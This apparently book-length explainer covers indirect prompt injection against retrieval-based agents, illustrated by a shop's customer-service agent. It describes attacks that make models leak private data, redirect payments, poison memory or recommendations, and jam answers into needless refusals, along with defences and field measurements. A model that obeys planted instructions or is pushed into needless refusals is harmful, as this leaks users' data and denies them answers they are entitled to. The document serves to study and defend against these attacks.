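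The table gives the three scores for five imaginary versions of the shop's agent. The undefended agent obeys 40% of planted instructions and completes 90% of tasks when it is not misled. The detector catches 80% of injections and raises a false alarm in 18% of harmless tasks, as in the earlier example with 20 documents. For simplicity, it raises no false alarms in tasks that contain an injection. Removing flagged text halves the agent's chance of completing a task, because the text sometimes contains something the agent needs. Training cuts the share of planted instructions the agent obeys to 10%.

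| Version of the agent | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 54% | 40% |
| Always stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops when the detector flags something | 74% | 11% | 8% |
| Removes flagged text and continues | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| Trained to ignore injections, no detector | 90% | 81% | 10% |

No attacks succeed against the agent that always stops, but it completes no tasks. Stopping on an alarm and removing the flagged text appear equally safe when measured by attack success, because they use the same detector, but removal completes about four times as many tasks under attack. The trained agent looks slightly worse than either on attack success but is far more useful.

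The choice between them depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose 1% of tasks contain an injection, a completed task is worth 1 point and a successful attack costs h points. On average, the agent that removes flagged text earns

0.99 × 0.82 + 0.01 × (0.47 − 0.08h) = 0.8165 − 0.0008h

and the trained agent earns

0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × (0.81 − 0.10h) = 0.8991 − 0.0010h

Removal is better only if h is above about 410. An injection that makes the agent mention a rival's product would not do that much harm, but one that leaks the shop's customer list might. The shop could therefore let the agent ignore injections while answering questions, and apply stricter checks before the agent uses any tool that can send data out.

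An agent gains little on AgentDojo by asking the user a question. If nobody answers, the task stays unfinished and the agent scores the same as if it had given up. A fair test of asking would need a simulated user and should count the questions the agent asks when nothing is wrong.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI tries to make its models ignore planted instructions by training them on conflicts between sources. Under what it calls the instruction hierarchy, models should trust system messages most, followed by developer, user and tool messages. A system message comes from OpenAI, a developer message from a company such as the shop, and a tool message from a program such as the search engine. The training tasks contain conflicting instructions, and the model should follow the one with the higher rank. OpenAI reports that models trained on these tasks better resist injections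 in tool outputs.

Ranking instructions leaves a gap, because under the basic rule a model may follow a lower-ranked instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher one. The customer's request to open a return doesn't forbid recommending a paid courier, so a planted recommendation might get through. The *Model Spec* closes this gap by giving tool outputs no authority unless someone delegates it. But the model then has to work out whether anyone has delegated authority, which is difficult when the user's request is vague.

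SecAlign, a training method from 2024, uses pairs of responses instead. Each training example contains a user's request and a document with an instruction planted in it. The preferred response carries out the request, and the rejected one carries out the planted instruction. It uses direct preference optimisation, which Sun and colleagues also used to teach models when to say "I don't know".

If the preferred response in training completes the user's task, the model learns to ignore the injection and carry on, but if it is a refusal such as "I can't help because this page looks unsafe", the model learns to stop. Both models could have the same attack success rate, so a developer who checked only that score would not notice that the second one gives up on the task.

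The training data also need some harmless documents that contain instructions. Otherwise the model might learn to omit useful instructions from its answers, such as the packing steps in a returns policy.

### How Google tested and trained Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such training performed against attacks designed to defeat it. Google DeepMind ran the tests on its own models, mainly the small Flash versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the paper reports with unusual openness how much the results depended on the kind of attack.

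In each test case, the user had a conversation of up to ten turns that included a private detail, such as a passport number, and then asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained a planted instruction. The attack succeeded only if the model made a working tool call that sent the private detail to the attacker. The attacker did not know the detail in advance, and the same planted text had to work across many different conversations.

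The team used three automated attack methods, TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, which all revise the planted text based on the model's responses. For each method, the paper reports the success rate of the best text it found, measured on new conversations. Without defences, at least one of the three methods succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of conversations in every setting. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

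These figures are for the model alone, without the other protections Google adds to its products. They also apply only when the agent retrieves the planted text, which a real attacker would first have to make happen.

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0. Four altered the prompt or the retrieved text by giving the model examples of injections, marking the retrieved text as untrusted, having another model paraphrase it, or adding a warning after it. The other four tried to identify attacks. One checked for improbable wording, one had the model check its own response, and two used a separate model as a judge. One judge received the retrieved text and the response, while the other received only the user's request and the response, and checked whether the response made sense without the retrieved text.

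The first tests used planted texts developed against the undefended model. Three of the four changes helped only slightly, while the fourth, the warning, worked much better. The warning differed from the examples mainly in that it came after the retrieved text instead of before it. The methods for detecting attacks had middling results. When the filter for improbable wording was set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

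The team next let the attacks adapt to each defence. Across the 24 combinations of eight defences and three attack methods, the adaptive version did at least as well as the original in 16 and worse in eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make it harder to search for a good attack without making the model much safer, so an attack developed elsewhere can still work. A tester should therefore try both the original and adaptive attacks and report the higher success rate.

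This is as close as the study comes to comparing the different responses. Marking the text, giving examples and adding a warning all encourage the model to ignore the injection. Paraphrasing is a mild form of removal. The four methods for identifying attacks correspond to stopping, because the study counted any attack they flagged as failed. But attack success doesn't measure how well each defence served users, since a refusal, a completed summary and a garbled reply all count the same if the private detail stays private. The paper separately measures how much the defences reduce usefulness, but on the older Gemini 1.5 and with attacks that did not adapt.

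### What the training changed

The team trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injections and finish the user's task. The team generated thousands of successful attacks across many kinds of conversations and tools, then used the warning to help produce a good response to each one. A filter kept only the responses that carried out the user's original request and did not try to follow the planted instruction. The team trained the model on these examples and with additional reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the team could test whether the model also resisted injections with a tool left out of training.

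The table shows attack success rates for passport numbers, with attacks adapted to each model and no external defences.

| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

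The average fell from about 89% to 42%, a drop of about 47 percentage points, which the paper describes as a reduction of about 47%. Nearly all of the protection against Beam Search, which relies on strings of random-looking characters, carried over to the calendar. Protection against attacks in ordinary language was weaker, and for TAP it hardly carried over at all. This is worrying if real attacks increasingly read like persuasive prose.

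Shi and colleagues also ran 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that the training had left out. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team writes that it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had tested only these older attacks.

Combining the defences worked best in the calendar setting. TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model alone, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against the trained model with the warning. The warning, a sentence at the end of the prompt, therefore helped more than the training did in this setting. But it told the model not to reveal private information, which is what these attacks were designed to make it do. It might do little against an attack designed to change the returns period, and it could stop the agent from sharing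 details with someone the user trusts.

Even 6.2% is high for an attack that can reach many people. The rate is the share of conversations in which one planted text worked. If 1,000 users with similar conversations asked about the same calendar event, the attacker would receive the details of about 62 of them without needing to know which users the attack would work on.

Google also wanted to avoid making the model less useful. Shi and colleagues report that the trained model scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot reply they prefer, which matched other top models. This score is good evidence that the training did no broad damage, but weak evidence about over-refusal in agents, because those conversations rarely involve a retrieved document with a suspicious passage. Shi and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 frequently ignored the planted instruction and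 put the user's request first, as it was trained to do, but they give no rate. In one example, the model also warned the user about a possible attack.

The study also shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. A model that follows instructions well may also follow planted ones, and a weak model may resist an attack only because it can't make the tool call correctly. If the shop upgrades its agent, it should repeat its injection tests, even if the new model is better at everything else.

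To compare attack success rates for newer models, readers need to know the same things as for Google's tests: who ran the test, whether the attacks could adapt, which protections were switched on, and whether a refusal counted as a success for the defence. A model with a 1% rate against a fixed set of old attacks could be at more risk than one with a 10% rate against attackers who kept trying. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

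### Keeping retrieved text away from the plan

All these responses require something to recognise the injection, whether a detector, the model or a person. CaMeL, a design that researchers proposed in 2025, reduces this dependence by limiting what a planted instruction can do if nobody notices it. It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the retrieved text. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
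2. A reading model extracts the required facts from the retrieved text. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the data against rules set in advance, such as a rule that customer addresses may go only to the shop's own couriers.

For the customer's return, the plan might be to look up the returns period, compare it with her delivery date and open a return if she is in time. Even if the planted passage completely fools the reading model, it can't get her address emailed to an outsider, because no step in the plan sends an email and the reading model can't add steps.

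The rules in the last step are necessary because an attacker may not need to add anything to the agent's plan. If the plan already includes sending an email to an address found on a page, an attacker could redirect the email by planting a different address there. Because the software records that the address came from an untrusted page, it can block the message or ask the user to approve it. Asking too often would again train people to click "yes", so someone has to write rules that rarely interrupt ordinary work.

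The separation also makes the agent less flexible. Some requests, such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks", can't be planned without reading the text. An agent that searches for an answer has a milder version of this problem, because it usually chooses its next search based on what it has just read. If the reading model finds no returns period, it can send back a fixed signal that the answer is missing, and the plan can respond with a second search or a refusal. If the model instead sent back advice in its own words about where to look, an attacker could use that advice to influence the plan.

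CaMeL protects the agent's actions much better than its answers. If the policy page falsely gives 90 days, the reading model will report 90, the comparison will come out wrong and the software will open a return that the shop should reject. No rule about where data may go would prevent this. Someone who asks only for the returns period gets little protection, because the answer itself comes from the page. For that question, the shop still needs a trustworthy source and an agent that declines to answer without one.

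## Experiments in which an attacker causes the refusal

An agent that declines whenever its evidence looks doubtful is vulnerable to jamming, in which an attacker adds a document to a collection so that the system declines a question it would otherwise answer. Suppose the shop also lists products from outside sellers, and one of them wants to discourage returns. If he tricked the agent into saying "no returns", a customer could check the policy page and complain. Instead, he adds text to his own product page that leads the agent to reply, "I couldn't find reliable information about returns." This reply gives the customer no claim to check, and agents say such things so often that she is unlikely to suspect tampering.

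The seller can cause the refusal without changing the policy page, by making the evidence as a whole look insufficient, unsafe or unreliable. The shop can notice this more easily than the customer, because it can see that the agent retrieved the policy page before claiming to have found nothing.

A forced refusal usually does less harm than a false answer. With the earlier penalties of 4 points for a wrong answer and 0.5 for declining, turning a right answer into a refusal lowers the score by 1.5 points, and turning it into a wrong answer lowers it by 5. Jamming would have to succeed more than three times as often to do the same damage, so the risk of jamming is a poor reason to stop an agent from declining. However, jamming could go unnoticed for longer.

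### One document among millions

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, is the main study of jamming. The researchers used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from MS-MARCO, a dataset built from web searches. Each dataset had its own collection of millions of documents. For each question, the attacker added one document. The system retrieved five, so at least four were normally clean. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

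A question counted as jammed if the system answered it, correctly or not, before the attacker added the document and did not answer it afterwards. The team left out questions that the system declined even before the attack, which were 7% to 51% of the set, depending on the model and retriever. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was an answer, and it matched human labels on over 90% of the replies checked.

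With the team's main method, the attacker jammed between 28% (Mistral) and 73% (Llama 3.1 8B) of questions. The planted document takes the place of a clean one, but that loss explains little of the effect. When the team retrieved only four clean documents, the three models tested stopped answering at most 10% of the questions.

The planted document reached the top five for the question it targeted more than 97% of the time, and never for the other test questions. An attacker could therefore suppress answers about returns without affecting those about delivery, and the shop's overall refusal rate might hardly change.

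The refusals also included plausible reasons. Before the attack, one system answered a question about how many seasons a television series had. After it was jammed, it produced a long explanation that its documents covered the show's production and release but not the number of seasons.

These results depend on an attacker who knew the exact wording of the question and could send the system thousands of trial queries. Two simpler methods needed no trial queries. Planting an explicit instruction to refuse succeeded from under 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of refusal. Fluent text written by another language model succeeded between 1% and 53% of the time.

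### Other models

Documents made for one model rarely worked on another. Among the six open models, a transferred document jammed between 0% and 19% of questions. On eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range was 0% to 13%. Some of these failures to answer may have come from losing a clean document, since that alone eliminated 10% of Llama-2-7B's answers.

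The attacker would do better to work directly against the target model, but Shafran and colleagues tried this on commercial models with only ten questions each. They jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, and the team calls its evidence on larger models inconclusive. The study shows that jamming is possible, but all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how well jamming would work against an agent running on a 2026 model.

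### Safety scores and vulnerability

Shafran and colleagues also compared resistance to jamming with scores on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers areas including toxicity, privacy and robustness. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score and was the least likely to produce toxic text, but was also the easiest to jam. They suggest that a model trained to avoid harmful replies will refuse more readily when an attacker makes a harmless question look risky.

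The comparison included only three models, too few to establish a general link, and for Mistral the team had to use the score of a modified version. The explanation is also incomplete, because Llama-2-7B was easier to jam even when the attacker wanted it to reply that information was missing, a reply that has little to do with harm. Averaged over the two question sets and two retrievers, this version of the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 46% on Vicuna-7B and 40% on Mistral.

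In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that safety training can be turned against the user. They tested thousands of harmless questions from each of three datasets, planting text intended to trigger a model's safety refusals. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the HotpotQA questions and about 25% in each of the other two datasets. Llama-2-7B refused between 58% and 97%. These models are also old, but the samples are much larger than ten.

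Developers can reduce such refusals. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, which found that harmful passages raise refusal rates, also tested shifting the model's internal state towards its state when answering harmless questions. This cut needless refusals by Llama-3.1-8B from 53.4% to 4.3%. The main results cover only harmless questions, so they don't show whether the adjusted model would still refuse harmful ones.

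A high safety score is therefore little evidence of whether an attacker can make the shop's agent refuse to answer. The shop has to test that separately, by planting documents in a copy of its own collection.

### Later measurements

*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) included a denial-of-service task in a benchmark of 100 questions about Chinese news. The attacker planted a false safety warning claiming that the other evidence was badly distorted. By default, the model received two passages, one of them planted, so the attacker controlled half the evidence instead of a fifth.

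The attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-4 and 72% on GPT-4o, but never on two small models, Baichuan 13B and ChatGLM 6B. Liang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to such warnings. The models that resisted the attack did not necessarily answer well, since on a separate measure of how accurately replies covered the facts, Baichuan scored 0.72 and ChatGLM only 0.51. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, lists the benchmark's weaknesses as its small sample and its restriction to Chinese.

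*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeats Shafran and colleagues' three methods on GPT-4o mini. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, the methods succeeded 59% to 87% of the time, compared with about 30% in the original study. The retrieval scores imply that planted texts filled most of the five retrieval slots, which would explain much of the difference. The paper also tests ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. All were substantially vulnerable to poisoned text, though Claude was the most resistant.

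An attacker may not need to plant a warning or an instruction. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but irrelevant passages with each question and told it to answer only from them. The model declined in all 147 runs, although it could answer about 84% of the questions from memory when it had no passages and a different prompt. A shop's agent should decline when it has only such evidence, but this means that an attacker who can push the policy page out of the search results can make the agent decline using only true statements.

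Counting refusals also misses some of the damage, because some attacks produce fluent but uninformative replies instead of open refusals. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 79% for such attacks.

### Quarantining the passage instead of the question

If one retrieved passage looks suspicious, the agent can set it aside and answer from the rest. Some filters try to find such passages by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The gibberish-like documents made with Shafran and colleagues' main method had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for clean documents, so a filter could separate them almost perfectly. A planted instruction in ordinary prose would not stand out by this measure.

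Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against all three methods. The table shows how often the attacker still made GPT-4o mini refuse questions from Natural Questions when each of six of the defences was in place.

| Defence | Planted instruction | Fluent text by a language model | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87% | 59% |
| Rewording the question | 88% | 97% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 85% | 88% | 63% |
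| RobustRAG (voting) | 53% | 11% | 11% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| InstructRAG | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| TrustRAG | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The perplexity filter had no effect here, even against the main method. Its threshold may have been too lenient, since the same kind of document was easy to separate in the earlier study.

TrustRAG did best. It filters out suspicious passages, then checks the remaining text against the model's own knowledge. AstuteRAG also uses that knowledge, but the model would have no such knowledge of the shop's policies. InstructRAG instead has the model explain how the retrieved text leads to an answer. This looks more promising for private documents, although this test did not include any.

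Training a model to ignore planted instructions can also help. Shafran and colleagues tested one such defence, SecAlign, on three models with 20 questions, and the main attack's success rate fell from 25–60% to 5–20%. StruQ, an older training defence, usually helped against explicit instructions but made the main attack more successful in eight of nine settings. A defence against injected commands may therefore not protect against jamming.

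The agent could also find the cause of a refusal with the earlier method of rerunning the question with each passage removed in turn. If it answers "30 days" only when the seller's page is gone, that page caused the refusal. None of these studies tested this check, which would require five extra runs and could miss an attacker who had planted two pages. It also doesn't distinguish an attack from an honest correction. A notice from the shop that its returns policy had changed might rightly stop the agent from quoting the old one, so the agent should consider who wrote a passage before setting it aside. False alarms would still remove some good passages.

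### Requiring agreement before declining

The agent could also read each passage separately, so that one passage cannot override the others, and decline to answer only if none of the trustworthy passages contains an answer.

RobustRAG, the voting defence, is the closest tested version of this idea. It did much better against fluent text than against planted instructions, where it still allowed 53% of refusals. Its guarantees apply only when the attacker controls a few passages, but in this test the attacker probably controlled most of them.

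Voting can also give an attacker a way to force a refusal. Suppose four of five pages give the answer as 30 days, the fifth gives none, and the shop requires a lead of at least three votes so that no single page can change the answer. An attacker who replaces one of the four with a page that gives 90 days cuts the lead to two, and the agent declines. Lowering the required lead would prevent this but make it easier to plant a false answer. For its own policies, the shop can avoid this trade-off by giving its official page priority over pages that outside sellers can edit.

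### Searching again, with more good pages to find

A second search with different wording may avoid the planted document or weaken its effect. In Shafran and colleagues' test, rewording the question cut jamming to between 2% and 16%, although the planted document still appeared in most of the searches. Even without an attack, rewording caused 5% to 14% of questions to lose their answers and 6% to 10% to gain one.

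The table shows no such benefit, probably because Zhang and colleagues' attacker had planted several texts. But they found that attacks were weaker in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier conversation. A second search is therefore worth trying, but it may fail if the attacker has planned for several wordings.

Retrieving ten documents instead of five helped less, reducing jamming from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B.

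Adding correct documents to the collection worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues did this for Natural Questions, the success rates of the three jamming methods fell from 59–87% to 1–5%. Correct documents replaced most of the planted ones among those retrieved. The strongest method for planting false answers still succeeded 50% of the time, so the added documents protected better against refusals than against false answers.

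The shop could apply this by stating the 30-day period on its help and order pages as well as in the policy. It would then have to update all three together, because an outdated copy would be misleading evidence.

### Naming the source that caused the refusal

When an agent names the cause of its refusal, people can check that cause. The agent might tell the customer that a seller's page interfered with its search, link her to the official returns page and send the passage to staff. None of these studies tested whether such messages help customers or help anyone discover an attack sooner.

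The explanation for a refusal should come from the software, which could, for instance, record which passage's removal restores the answer. The model's explanation is less reliable because the planted text may have shaped it too. In the television example, a reader who trusted the model's explanation would have blamed a gap in the documents.

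## Reports from deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the attacks themselves. How often the shop's agent would encounter an attack in ordinary work depends on how many people put text aimed at AI systems into web pages, emails and documents. Published counts range from about eight web pages in a million to one résumé in a hundred, partly because researchers counted different things.

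### Web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, because tutorials and news articles often quote such phrases. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, on 9,676 pages. At that rate, the detector in the earlier example would raise about 1,550 false alarms for every correct one.

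The true number of injected pages is probably higher. The search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages, text inside images, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. But about 45% of the injections it found were in HTTP headers, data that a server sends with a page and that an agent may never pass to its model.

An agent's exposure also depends on where it searches. The injected pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. The most popular sites generally had lower injection rates, but shopping and job-listing sites had raised rates even when they ranked near the top. About 18% of the injections were in material outsiders had supplied to a platform, such as job adverts. A shop that lists products from outside sellers is therefore more likely to host an injection than one that writes all its own pages.

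Khodayari and colleagues also searched two services that scan internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table lists them by aim. Some had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
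| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common aim of the injected instructions was disruption. Data theft, the attacker's aim in Google's tests of Gemini, was very rare. Much of the disruption targeted crawlers that collect web pages in bulk. But an agent that obeyed such an instruction while helping a customer would leave the customer without an answer, much as jamming does.

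Requests not to reuse content differ from attacks because the publisher is stating a preference about its own page. An agent can respect that preference by looking for another source. If a detector reports the page as an attack, someone will waste time investigating it.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. Its early searches mostly returned harmless text, such as research papers and security articles about injection, so the team used Gemini to judge the matches in context and had people review the results. The team found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data. A few pages contained instructions to delete the user's files, which Google considers unlikely to work.

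Google reported that malicious finds rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the count could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

### How models reacted to real finds

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model got each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%) and pointed it out in 838 (16%). Another 654 runs (13%) ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In the remaining 70% or so, the model neither followed the instruction nor mentioned it.

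Models followed 3.9% of the instructions when they received pages as plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received the HTML. The HTML often shows that a passage is invisible to human readers, and converting a page to plain text removes that clue. This is a reason for the shop to record which text is hidden on outside pages before it indexes them.

In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, much like the models that noticed a contradiction and still repeated the false claim. The test covered only summaries, so we can't infer from it what an agent with tools would have done next.

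### Emails and links

Microsoft (2026) reported in September that an email alarm for hidden instructions was mostly flagging other things. The alarm looked for a type of invisible character that can hide text from people but not from an AI system. The first version also flagged the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining hits came from email-security software, mailbox providers and researchers.

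The alarm flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. One phishing campaign, which offered business loans, accounted for about 96% of the flagged messages. Microsoft examined a sample and found that the senders had used the invisible characters to split words such as "funding", so that spam filters would not recognise them. The sample contained no instructions to an AI system.

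The alarm count rose about sixtyfold overnight, but it was not a reliable measure of prompt injection. The alarms were still useful, because the messages were fraudulent and an agent loses nothing by ignoring them. But the campaign nearly stopped at weekends and dropped sharply after 15 May, so the share of alarms with any given cause kept changing. An operator has to keep reading samples of what its detector flags, since last month's sample may be a poor guide to this month's alarms.

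In an earlier report, from February, Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. Some websites had added "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the user's assistant with a ready-made prompt. The prompt included a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. It counted prompts rather than emails or clicks, so the figures don't give a rate.

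These links are a borderline case of indirect injection. The text reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a detector that screens only retrieved pages would miss it. The prompt is also meant to raise the assistant's trust in a source, which could affect many later answers, rather than to supply a false answer to a particular question.

Summaries of such reports can introduce errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives the number of companies as over 50, but that figure appears to be the number of prompts.

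### Résumés

Job applicants have a clear motive to influence software that screens them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector searched for text that software can read but people can't see, then used a language model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

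Manual checks suggested that 86% of the detector's flags were correct, which would lower the 1% figure to about 0.9%. The researchers still call 1% a lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. They found no hidden text in a sample of 100 résumés the detectors had not flagged. But the sample is so small that the rate among unflagged résumés could still be as high as about 3%, which would make the true share several times the published one.

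More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills or extra experience but no instructions. The applicants hoped to match more of the employer's keywords. If the hidden claims are false, they are misleading evidence rather than injected instructions. Some applicants were already doing this in 2019, before language models were common in hiring. Only about 140 of the flagged résumés contained instructions, or 1 in 1,400 of the whole collection, which is close to the 1 in 1,000 assumed in the earlier calculation about alarms.

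Duke University's news item about the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, says at least 1% of the résumés contained hidden instructions. This overstates the study's figure for instructions more than tenfold.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 of these résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Prompt Guard caught 5 of the 100 and raised about 6 false alarms. PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to look for injections, caught 7 and raised about 5. DataSentinel caught 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé.

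Almost half of Prompt Guard's alarms were correct, a much higher share than the earlier calculation would suggest, because it flagged very few harmless résumés. Its detection rate was low partly because it is designed to detect instructions, and a hidden list of skills contains none. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text can catch both hidden instructions and hidden skill lists, and hireEZ now uses detectors that do this.

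### What happened in documented cases

In the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711), Microsoft 365 Copilot obeyed planted instructions. Pchelnikau explains in *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* that an ordinary-looking email or document could make Copilot send a user's emails, files and chats to an attacker, without the user clicking anything or getting a warning. Microsoft made the main fix on its own servers in June 2025, so customers did not have to do anything to get it.

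The wider problem remained after that repair. In March 2026, Underhill reported in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that researchers at the security company Permiso had used text in emails to manipulate Copilot's summaries. An attacker could use this method to put a phishing message in a summary that the user trusts. Both cases show that an attack could work, but not how many people were harmed.

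The effects of the "Summarize with AI" prompts varied by assistant and changed over time. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the reported behaviour in Copilot. Its safeguards include filtering prompts and separating users' instructions from outside content. Users can also view and delete what Copilot has remembered, which matters because a new filter may not remove entries already saved.

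In other cases, people found the planted text by examining the document. News reports in July 2025 revealed that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their papers. In 2026, a US court sanctioned a plaintiff over hidden text in a filing. In *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, Walsh (2026) compares such hidden text to the white-on-white text that websites once used to fool search engines.

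Hidden text in a paper or filing proves that someone tried to influence an AI system. Checking whether the system followed the text also requires its output, preferably alongside its output for a copy without the hidden text. The court could at least punish the person responsible, because the filing has their name on it. The shop could likewise punish a seller who plants text in a product page, but not whoever runs an anonymous website.

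Some attackers have tried to make agents send money. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment and another that directed payments to a donation link. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites that tried to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Finding out whether any agent paid would require its logs or the payment records.

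Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it takes as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases. Successful attacks on well-known products are named and reported in the press, but this usually doesn't happen when an agent ignores a planted instruction and answers the question. Attacks that succeeded unnoticed are also missing, and operators choose which incidents to publish.

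### Warnings, blocked messages and needless refusals

The counts above measure planted text and alarms, not how often deployed assistants warned their users or declined questions they could have answered. System cards don't provide this information either, because their attack success rates come from tests.

Microsoft says that Copilot automatically blocks or ignores malicious content that it detects. Blocking, unlike ignoring, risks removing information that the user needed, so a single total for "attacks stopped" would hide this difference.

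In July 2026, Microsoft began previewing a stricter protection for email. When it detects prompt injection in a message, it classifies the message as phishing, and it automatically quarantines high-confidence threats before AI tools can process them. Quarantine protects even an agent that would have obeyed the injected instruction, but a false alarm removes a legitimate message.

Suppose a courier emails the shop about delayed deliveries and includes a warning about prompt injection that quotes an example. If the filter quarantines the email, the shop's agent may tell a customer that it has no information about delays. The customer has no reason to suspect the filter and probably won't complain about it, so complaints will undercount needless refusals of this kind even if the shop records every complaint.

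The shop could directly measure the needless refusals caused by the filter. Staff could read a random sample of the quarantined messages, restore the harmless ones to a copy of the index, and rerun the questions that the agent had declined. If the agent now answers a question correctly, the filter had caused it to decline that question needlessly.

A count of blocked messages can't replace this check. If Microsoft had counted every hit on 9 February as a blocked injection, its total would have exceeded 1.3 million, although nearly all of the hits came from an ordinary phishing campaign.
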